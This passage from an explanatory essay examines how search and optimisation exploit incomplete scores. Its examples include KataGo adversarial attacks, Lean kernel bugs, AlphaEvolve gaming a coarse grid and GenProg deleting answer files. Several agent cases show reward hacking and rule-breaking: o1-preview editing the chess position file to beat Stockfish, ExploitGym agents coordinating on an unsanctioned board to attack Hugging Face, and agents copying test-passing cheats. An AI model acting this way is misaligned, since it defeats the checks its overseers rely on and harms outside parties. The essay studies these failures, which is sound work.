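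They also proved that this can happen even when the program evaluates every position perfectly. Take a game with two moves in every position and a critical rate of 1. The share of positions that are wins is 100 per cent immediately after the winning move and zero immediately after the losing move. This gap halves with each further level, so ten levels down it is about 0.1 percentage points. Most positions in a full tree are near the bottom, so a program that explores all moves evenly and averages the results ends up comparing two almost identical numbers.

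The proof requires a setting that forces nearly even exploration, but the experiments also showed the effect at more ordinary settings. The relevance to real games is less certain. Nguyen and Ramanujan found a critical rate above 0.9 in between 40 and 50 per cent of the chess positions they sampled, but the rate varies from position to position in chess and is constant in their games.

### The empty translation

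Translation programs also search, although they have no model of a changing world. A neural translation model gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. Checking every translation would take far too long, so programs normally use beam search, which builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most probable partial ones at each step.

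Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

The model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, while beam search with a width of ten scored 30.3. Beam search did better because it was too weak to find the most probable translation for 57.7 per cent of sentences.

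A model can score an empty translation above a good one because the probabilities of the words multiply. If it gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 70 per cent, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.08 per cent. If it also gives a 0.1 per cent chance to stopping immediately, the empty translation scores higher. The problem is worst for long sentences, and the best-scoring translation was empty for nearly all of those with more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

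Banning very short translations did not solve the problem, because exact search then tended to return translations only a little longer than the minimum. But when Stahlberg and Byrne told the program the correct length, exact search scored 37.9, slightly better than beam search's 37.0 on the same subset of sentences. Exact search was therefore useful once something else had corrected the model's bias towards short sentences.

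Less extreme searches show the same bias. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that quality peaked with a beam of ten and fell with wider beams as translations became too short. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) uses exact search to list a model's highest-rated translations, revealing errors that a weaker search would hide.

### Attacks on Go programs

A Go program has a perfect model of how each move changes the board, but its value function makes mistakes that an opponent can search for. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network but not inspect its parameters. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

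The attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker otherwise plays weakly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

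KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others: training KataGo against new attackers over nine rounds, and using a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The defences worked well against existing attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded as the defender searched more, measured in visits (roughly, positions examined) per move.

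| Defender | Attacker's wins, by the defender's visits per move |
|---|---|
| Original KataGo (2022) | 97% at 4,096; 82% at 1 million; 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo trained on ring positions (2023) | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo trained on ring positions (May 2024) | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of defence, first attacker | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds of defence, second attacker | 42% at 65,536 |
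| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 |

Extra search always helped the defender, but how much depended on the attack. It nearly eliminated one attack on the network that had gone through nine rounds of defence, while another still won 42 per cent of games against 65,536 visits. Against the original KataGo, even 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, left the attacker winning most games. (That figure comes from only 50 games.)

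Search can correct a misjudged position if it reaches later positions that the value function judges correctly. When the function stays wrong until just before the capture, most branches end too early, at positions it wrongly scores as wins. Humans avoid these traps easily, so the problem is what the network has learned about rings. Searching further ahead can work around this, but it takes a lot of computation.

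### Failed plans and unwelcome ones

A robot that walks into a hedge has failed by its own score, because its software predicted a short route and it never arrived. The robot that crossed the flower bed took exactly the eight steps its software predicted, so its model was accurate, but its score didn't account for the flower bed.

Comparing the predicted score with the real one separates these two cases. Tian and colleagues' method of executing every plan would therefore expose the robot in the hedge but not the robot in the flowers. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a similar distinction formally. Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking has one in model exploitation. For example, if one reward counts an agent's presses of a red button and another counts its presses of a blue one, the rewards call for different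 actions, and no change to the model of consequences can affect that.

Nearly all the studies in this section concern plans that fail. They are good evidence that a stronger search can make a planner worse, but not that it finds working plans that break unwritten rules. The safety limit violated in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* was one the researchers had stated. The empty translation is a borderline case because it gets the best possible score and breaks a rule too obvious to write down, but is useless as a translation.

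Better models could even make violations more likely. A plan to cheat usually fails if it depends on a false prediction, but may succeed once the prediction is right. Improving a planner's model therefore reduces the failures described here but doesn't fill the gaps in the score.

The closest example of a working but unwelcome plan is an earlier attack by Wang and colleagues, which won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. The attacker secures a small corner and leaves stray stones in KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules in use leave out this convention and count the board as it stands. Under those rules, KataGo gets no points for that territory and the attacker wins. When the researchers stopped KataGo from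 passing too early, the same attacker lost all 1,000 games.

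## What do surprising solutions look like when the rules are complete?

The attacker that got KataGo to pass too early won because the computer rules leave out a convention that human players observe. Gaps like this are rare in Go and chess, where a win within the rules is nearly all that players want. A legal move that no expert expected may be good or bad, but it rarely breaks an unstated rule.

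### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the time. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Players traditionally avoided such a move so early in a game because it lets the opponent build solid territory along the edge.

AlphaGo combined human habits with search. DeepMind trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it predicted the human's next move 57 per cent of the time. A second network, the value function, learned from games the program played against itself. In each simulation, the search followed the move with the highest value of

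Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations of a move, and P is the probability the policy network gives that move. n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c is a constant. AlphaGo then played the move it had tried most often.

A move with a P of one in 10,000 starts with a bonus a thousand times smaller than a move with a P of one in ten, so the search tries it late. But the bonus shrinks with every trial, and after enough trials the choice depends on Q. According to David Silver, who led the project, the program estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, but looking ahead led it to play the move anyway. In the garden, the equivalent is the strip of gravel that the couriers avoided only out of habit.

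One commentator, a top-ranked professional, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous autumn, said no human would play it and came to find it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match 4–1. Winning one game is weak evidence that the move was good, but most experts who studied the position afterwards admired the move.

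AlphaGo's surprising moves in the fourth game were simply bad. Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had also assigned a very low probability, and AlphaGo's value function estimated the result wrongly for several turns. AlphaGo then made a series of odd moves and lost.

### Proofs that nobody expected

Proof checkers bring similarly complete rules to mathematics. Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, and that a computer normally checks it. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and a small component called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof. An AI system can try a million bad proofs without harm, because the kernel rejects them all. A search for proofs that referees approve would be riskier,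 since it would favour errors that look convincing.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with Lean versions. The result concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both formulas have one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column. A 20 × 20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

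Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n grid takes at least

exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

additions and multiplications, for some constant c. The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the total eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps.

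Anthropic's proof was surprising because it uses almost no algebraic geometry, the tool a long-running research programme had planned to use to separate the permanent from the determinant. The proof splits the problem into two cases and settles one by diagonalisation, according to Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Diagonalisation means building an object that differs from every item on a list, and Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". Experts have no reason to trust the theorem less because they would never have tried this method.

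An earlier proof, of the Unique Games Conjecture, was much stranger. OpenAI released it in October 2026. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In messages that Aaronson published, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, called the central construction "some alien craziness" and said the paper was impossible to read without AI help. Within a month, Moshkovitz had studied the proof closely with colleagues and was lecturing on it.

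The rules of proof checking cover truth completely, but not everything else mathematicians want. Fortnow remarks that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques for proving new theorems, and the kernel doesn't check whether a proof teaches any. The Unique Games paper broke an unstated expectation, that specialists can read a published proof, and this took up a few weeks of their time.

### Can a search fool the checker?

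A checker is a program, so it can contain errors for a search to find. The Collatz conjecture holds that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that the proof checker Lean accepted. It relied on a bug in Lean's kernel, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. The developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

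The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independently written second checker. Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knows of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. De Moura replies that fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before the Lean report. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. That seems a good defence of second checkers, provided people keep them up to date.

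In October, Lean began shipping with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Joachim Breitner, who developed con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

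### Proving the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the mathematician meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's mathematics blog Xena, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so an AI system asked to prove or disprove this statement could correctly disprove it in a moment.

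That mistake is easy to notice because everyone knows the theorem is true, but a mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is harder to notice. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Miltiadis Karazoupis (2026) deliberately replaced the requirement that two primes add up to the target with the requirement that subtracting the target from their sum gives 0. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore meet the altered requirement for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six kernels accepted the proof.

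The best-known accidental case is Erdős Problem 124, one of many questions the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. It concerns sets of different whole numbers, all at least 3, for which the sum of 1/(d − 1) over every number d in the set is at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the numbers in such a set, using each power at most once.

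Erdős asked two versions of the question. In the easier one, 1 counts as a power of every chosen number, so the available powers of 3, 4 and 7 are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49 and so on. For example, 20 is 16 + 3 + 1. The harder version leaves out the 1s, and can leave out other small powers too, but requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor.

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved the easier version within hours and wrote the proof in Lean. One short argument goes as follows.

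1. List all the powers in increasing order.
2. Suppose that sums of the entries so far reach every whole number up to their total, T. If the next entry, M, is at most T + 1, then adding it extends the reach to every number up to T + M.
3. For each chosen number d, the powers of d below M add up to at least (M − 1)/(d − 1), by the formula for a geometric series.
4. The sum of 1/(d − 1) is at least 1, so all the powers below M add up to at least M − 1.
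5. M is therefore never more than T + 1, and the sums eventually reach every whole number.

Without the 1s, step 4 fails. For 3, 4 and 7, the guaranteed total falls short by 3, and numbers such as 5 and 8 cannot be made. A proof for all large numbers then needs another idea.

Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, discussed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread from the Lean community's chat archive. Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had published this version of the problem in two obscure collections in 1997. But this version was about as hard as a competition problem, and the solution did not appear to help with the harder question in the original 1996 paper. Bloom suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Mindplex quotes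 in *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, said that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis.

Aristotle broke no rule here. The Lean statement matched the one on the website, and the omission was nearly thirty years old. Anyone who runs a prover on a long list of open problems should expect many of its early successes to come from misstated problems. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 problems contain a mistake that makes them easy, and that the prover solves half of those but only 1 per cent of the rest. Misstated problems then make up about 72 per cent of its successes. A stronger prover that solves all 50, along with 40 per cent of the rest, finds more of the loopholes, but they make up only about 12 per cent of its successes.

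Mathematicians use AI systems to find mistakes in formal problem statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes an open collection of formal problems that AI systems periodically attempt, either solving a problem or prompting someone to revise it. It sorts misstatements by whether the translation into Lean was wrong, the original left out details, or the original did not say what its author intended. The question in Problem 978 is whether a polynomial of degree k takes infinitely many values that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. The answer is trivially no if one such power divides every value, so the corrected version excludes that case.

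People settled the meaning of Problem 728 after the AI system Aristotle had already proved one reading of it. The problem concerns divisibility between products of factorials, and the website's wording was vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Kevin Barreto announced Aristotle's proof on 4 January 2026. Participants in the site's forum then identified the reading they thought was intended, and Barreto asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro the next day to extend the argument to it. The participants now regard the problem as fully solved.

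Checking a statement is harder when it depends on long definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem whose statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena's post, the best evidence that those definitions are correct is that the proof exists. This makes sense, because an error in a list that claims to be complete would probably make the theorem false and so unprovable. But the proof's existence doesn't help rule out errors that make a statement easier to prove, like the one in the Goldbach example.

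Sometimes the Lean code covers only part of the result. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

A correct formal theorem also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying written proof is correct. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof and the written proof don't correspond. Their objection doesn't undermine the theorem, because Lean's kernel checked a proof of it, but it means that Lean hasn't checked the written proof.

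### Searching for constructions

Solving many mathematical problems means finding an object instead of a proof, so an ordinary program can score each attempt. In a 2025 paper, Georgiev and colleagues gave 67 such problems to AlphaEvolve, which matched the best known result on most and improved on several.

Some of these scores are as reliable as a proof checker. In 2025, DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had arranged 593 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The previous record was 592. The arrangement has whole-number coordinates, so a computer can check every distance exactly, however strange the arrangement looks and however the program found it.

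Other scores are approximations, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited them. One scorer tested a continuous condition only at separate points. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible average, and the scorer checks the values at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200πx) equals 1 at all of those points. It falls to −1 between them and its average is 0, so it scores better than valid candidates with a positive average. A finer grid helps only until the search finds a function that oscillates faster.

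A better scorer allows for how far the function could drop between the points. If the function's slope never exceeds L and the points are a distance h apart, its value can't drop more than L × h/2 below the lowest value checked. For cos(200πx), L is about 628 and h is 0.01, so the drop could be as large as 3.14. A scorer that subtracts this allowance gets −2.14 and rejects the function. It will also reject some good functions with steep slopes, which is usually an acceptable trade-off. Georgiev and colleagues recommended exact arithmetic and cautious bounds of this kind, among other remedies.

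A scorer can also be exact but cover too few cases. In the Kakeya problem, the goal is to find a small set that contains a line in every direction, in a number system with p elements. AlphaEvolve can score a construction only for particular values of p, but mathematicians want one that works for infinitely many. For one version of the problem, AlphaEvolve found a pattern by scoring particular cases. The team then used a second AI system to prove that the pattern holds in general, and a third to write the proof in Lean.

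The same system, AlphaEvolve, packed the spheres and exploited a coarse grid. Strong search is safe to the extent that the check captures what people want, and mathematicians can often write a check that comes very close. Mistakes also do little harm in mathematics, because a trivial proof of a misstated conjecture damages nothing, and the mathematician can correct the statement and run the search again.

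## What have search systems and AI agents done when the test was incomplete?

Few people outside mathematics can write a test as complete as a proof checker. An engineer who wants a robot that jumps, or a program that sorts, has to choose a measurement that usually goes with jumping or sorting. Researchers have told stories about the results for decades, and some of them have become exaggerated through retelling.

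### Jumping, sorting and landing

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 first-hand anecdotes from researchers who use evolutionary search. The anecdotes were chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, assuming that only a jump would raise it. Some creatures evolved into tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the greatest height that each creature's lowest block reached, which seemed to rule out the towers because a tower's lowest block stays on the ground. Some of the next creatures scored nearly ten times as well. Krcah watched them and saw that each was a long pole with a heavy head. It kicked its foot off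 the ground, fell head first and swung the foot into the air.

Nobody had specified that a creature must leave the ground, and exploiting that omission didn't take a strong search. Lehman and colleagues observe that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended behaviour, and toppling over takes much less coordination than jumping. Using a weak search doesn't prevent this kind of failure, because it may well find the loophole first.

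GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software, breeds variants of the code and scores each one by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program with a bug. Their tests checked that the output numbers were in order, but not that they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

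This program would also have passed a held-out test of the same kind, whatever list that test used. Neither test checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a correct answer stored in a file. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores. The researchers read the top-scoring programs and found that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave that variant and all the others full marks because it had nothing to compare their output against. GenProg produced working repairs after the researchers fixed their scores or banned the unwanted behaviour.

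In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the brakes that stop aircraft on a carrier deck. A simulator calculated the forces, and the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, which made Feldt suspicious. The solutions applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the number rolled over to zero. This case is closer to the robot that walks into a hedge than to the one that crosses the flower bed, because the brakes worked only in a faulty model.

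### Thompson's circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known evolved design, an electronic circuit that distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 × 10 corner of a reprogrammable chip. A computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches. The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates, about 250,000 tests in all, and took two to three weeks.

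Digital circuit designers normally keep every signal at 0 or 1 and use a clock to keep the parts in step. Thompson left out these constraints to see what evolution could do with the physics of the silicon. Without a clock, the circuit had to measure intervals about 100,000 times longer than the few nanoseconds each of its cells takes to react, which many people thought was impossible.

The final circuit used only 32 cells, and its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson afterwards fixed cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Fixing some cells made the circuit worse, even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. Thompson suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

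Later accounts of the circuit are more dramatic than Thompson's paper. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that the circuit had 37 working gates and could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of five disconnected cells. In Thompson's paper, holding one disconnected cell at a constant value did severe damage, but doing the same to any of those in the top-left corner had only a small effect. The circuit also worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, although Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. It made brief errors when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows.

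Thompson also moved the final population to another part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

This search was strong by the standards of the time, and it had to be, because none of the 50 random starting circuits showed any ability to do the task and the last visible errors disappeared only at around generation 4,100. Using the physics of the chip broke no rule, since Thompson had deliberately allowed it. But the score did not measure whether the circuit would work on other chips or in other weather, as an engineer would want. Thompson recognised this and proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips held at different temperatures.

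### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed the points would reflect how well a boat raced.

The agent found a lagoon where its boat could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, the agent averaged 20 per cent more points than human players. Judged by score alone, it seemed to be an excellent racer, though anyone watching the boat could see the problem.

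DeepMind (2020) describes this as a case of reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster. But according to OpenAI, the points came from the game itself. That makes the case more worrying, because the researchers had used the existing score unchanged. People have little trouble with that score because they mostly understand that the aim of a racing game is to finish the race.

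The boat race fits the argument about unstated rules very well. Neither the score nor the agent's instructions included finishing the race, and OpenAI reports that the agent earned more points by circling than it could have by racing normally. But the search was ordinary reinforcement learning, and a loop past three targets is probably easier to learn than a whole course, so this is weak evidence that stronger search is more dangerous.

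### Chess against Stockfish

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and three colleagues at Palisade Research asked several language-model agents to beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the agents played black and entered their moves through a command line, which also let them run programs and edit files.

The goal was to win at chess, which a human player would take to mean winning by legal moves. In one game, OpenAI's o1-preview was losing to the chess engine Stockfish when it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the position of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned. Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) quotes this reasoning. In other attempts, the agent used Stockfish to choose its own moves.

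The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model. o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of them and DeepSeek R1 in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview won this way, in 6 per cent of its games. These were the only two models that tried to cheat without a hint, although Morris writes that "many of the AIs cheated". GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried after a hint, and three other models failed to use the game's files and tools effectively, as Dataconomy's *These AI models would rather hack than play fair* (2025) reports. The finished version of o1 did not try to cheat, according to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, an article on Chess.com.

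Critics objected that the set-up invited this behaviour. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who thinks it is wildly anthropomorphic to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it uses the moves available to it. López adds that the models probably hadn't received proper instructions to play legally.

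Bergstrom has a point about the word "cheating", but if nobody told the models to play legally, the study is a better example of an unstated constraint, because people know to follow the rules of chess without being told. The wording of the prompt is a bigger problem for the figures. The prompt included the phrase "Take a look around", and attempts became less common when the researchers removed it, so the 37 per cent is a poor guide to what o1-preview would have done with a plainer prompt.

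As with the request for a place in a full gym class, the task left the models very little chance of an honest win. They needed little search to think of the alternative, since the reasoning within a single game was enough. Carrying it out was harder, and only about one in six of o1-preview's attempts led to a win.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, an agent has to break into a target program and bring back a secret string. The instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail, but OpenAI's scorer checked only the string.

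OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated from one another, but they were not. Many of the tasks were also impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of them cannot be solved using the specified weakness alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that an agent that had judged its task impossible set up an unsanctioned message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents were posting there within a few hours. One suggested a shortcut that would give the answer to any task, and another confirmed that it worked. All this took less than four hours, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation. About 1,200 agents used the board over the next few days, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

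The agents would have earned full marks by submitting the answer from the shortcut, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent days trying to get past this nonexistent check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly hoped to learn how the scorer worked, although early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described their aim as stealing test solutions.

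The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Checking a result by watching the winner, as in the Krcah example, is much harder when a thousand agents each produce millions of words of transcript.

In this case the agents broke a rule they had been given. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but over 90 per cent of the agents active on the board at its height joined in. One agent, quoted in the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, judged the attack malicious and declined to take part.

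Unlike the stated rules in a flight-booking program, an instruction to a language model is text that may or may not affect what the model does, and the ExploitGym score did not depend on whether the agents followed it. The garden robot's score also ignored the rule, but the robot had no information about the flowers, whereas these agents knew the rule and discussed it at length.

The attack needed a great deal of search, but the shortcut needed little, since an agent proposed it within an hour of the board's first message. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

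The investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and found several errors in the agents' work. Still, the broad pattern extends beyond this incident. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 cases at four large AI companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

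### How one agent's discovery reaches the rest

Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a shortcut, and every agent that sees the shortcut uses it. The chance that at least one agent finds it is about 70 per cent, whether they work in isolation or share everything. In isolation, an average of only about one agent uses it. With sharing, any discovery reaches all 1,200, so the average rises to about 840.

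*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how often AI agents engage in reward hacking, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told the agent not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An automatic check accepted any code that passed the visible tests.

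Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent broke the rule. Others could read a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled to show whether the check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Other models responded less strongly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

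A teammate's cheat shows an agent a method, and the acceptance label suggests that the method is allowed. Both seem to influence whether the agent cheats. When Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

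Some agents cheated without an example to follow. Vaid told 68 single agents that the check would accept code that passed the visible tests, and 30 of them cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated in a comparison group that had an empty team record and was not told this. Knowing what the score rewarded was apparently enough for many agents to break a rule that did not affect the score.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and showed every agent the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

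These experiments provide little evidence about strong search, because the cheat takes only a few lines of code and no honest program could pass. As in the OpenAI incident, the agents broke a rule in their instructions. The experiments provide much better evidence about what happens after the cheat is first discovered, when the timing of a warning makes a large difference. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the record had left the cheat unlabelled, but 82 per cent did if the check had already accepted it. Vaid recommends that such systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests.

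## Does more search produce more violations?

The boat, the chess agents and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all exploited flaws in how they were scored. None of the accounts of these cases compares the same system with more and less search, so they cannot show whether more search makes such behaviour more likely.

When a language model writes code, "more search" can mean drawing more candidates, letting the model reason for longer, training it further with reinforcement learning, switching to a more capable model, or giving it a longer task, which leaves more decisions to the model. Drawing more candidates makes rare outputs more likely to appear but doesn't change the model. Further reinforcement learning changes which outputs are rare, so a finding about one method is weak evidence about the other.

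### Two experiments from 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimising against a reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it compare about 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, tracking that model's score as the proxy objective and the gold model's score as the true objective.

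The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas fit the gold score, R:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β the later decline, and both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For example, a gold score that peaked at 19 draws (2 nats) would return to its starting level at about 8,100 draws (8 nats). With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed it with 60,000.

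The curves bend because selection increasingly favours the reward model's errors. Larger reward models with more training data did better. The gold scores come from a model rather than a person, and the curves measure lost quality rather than violations, since a low score can mean a dull or padded answer as easily as a broken rule.

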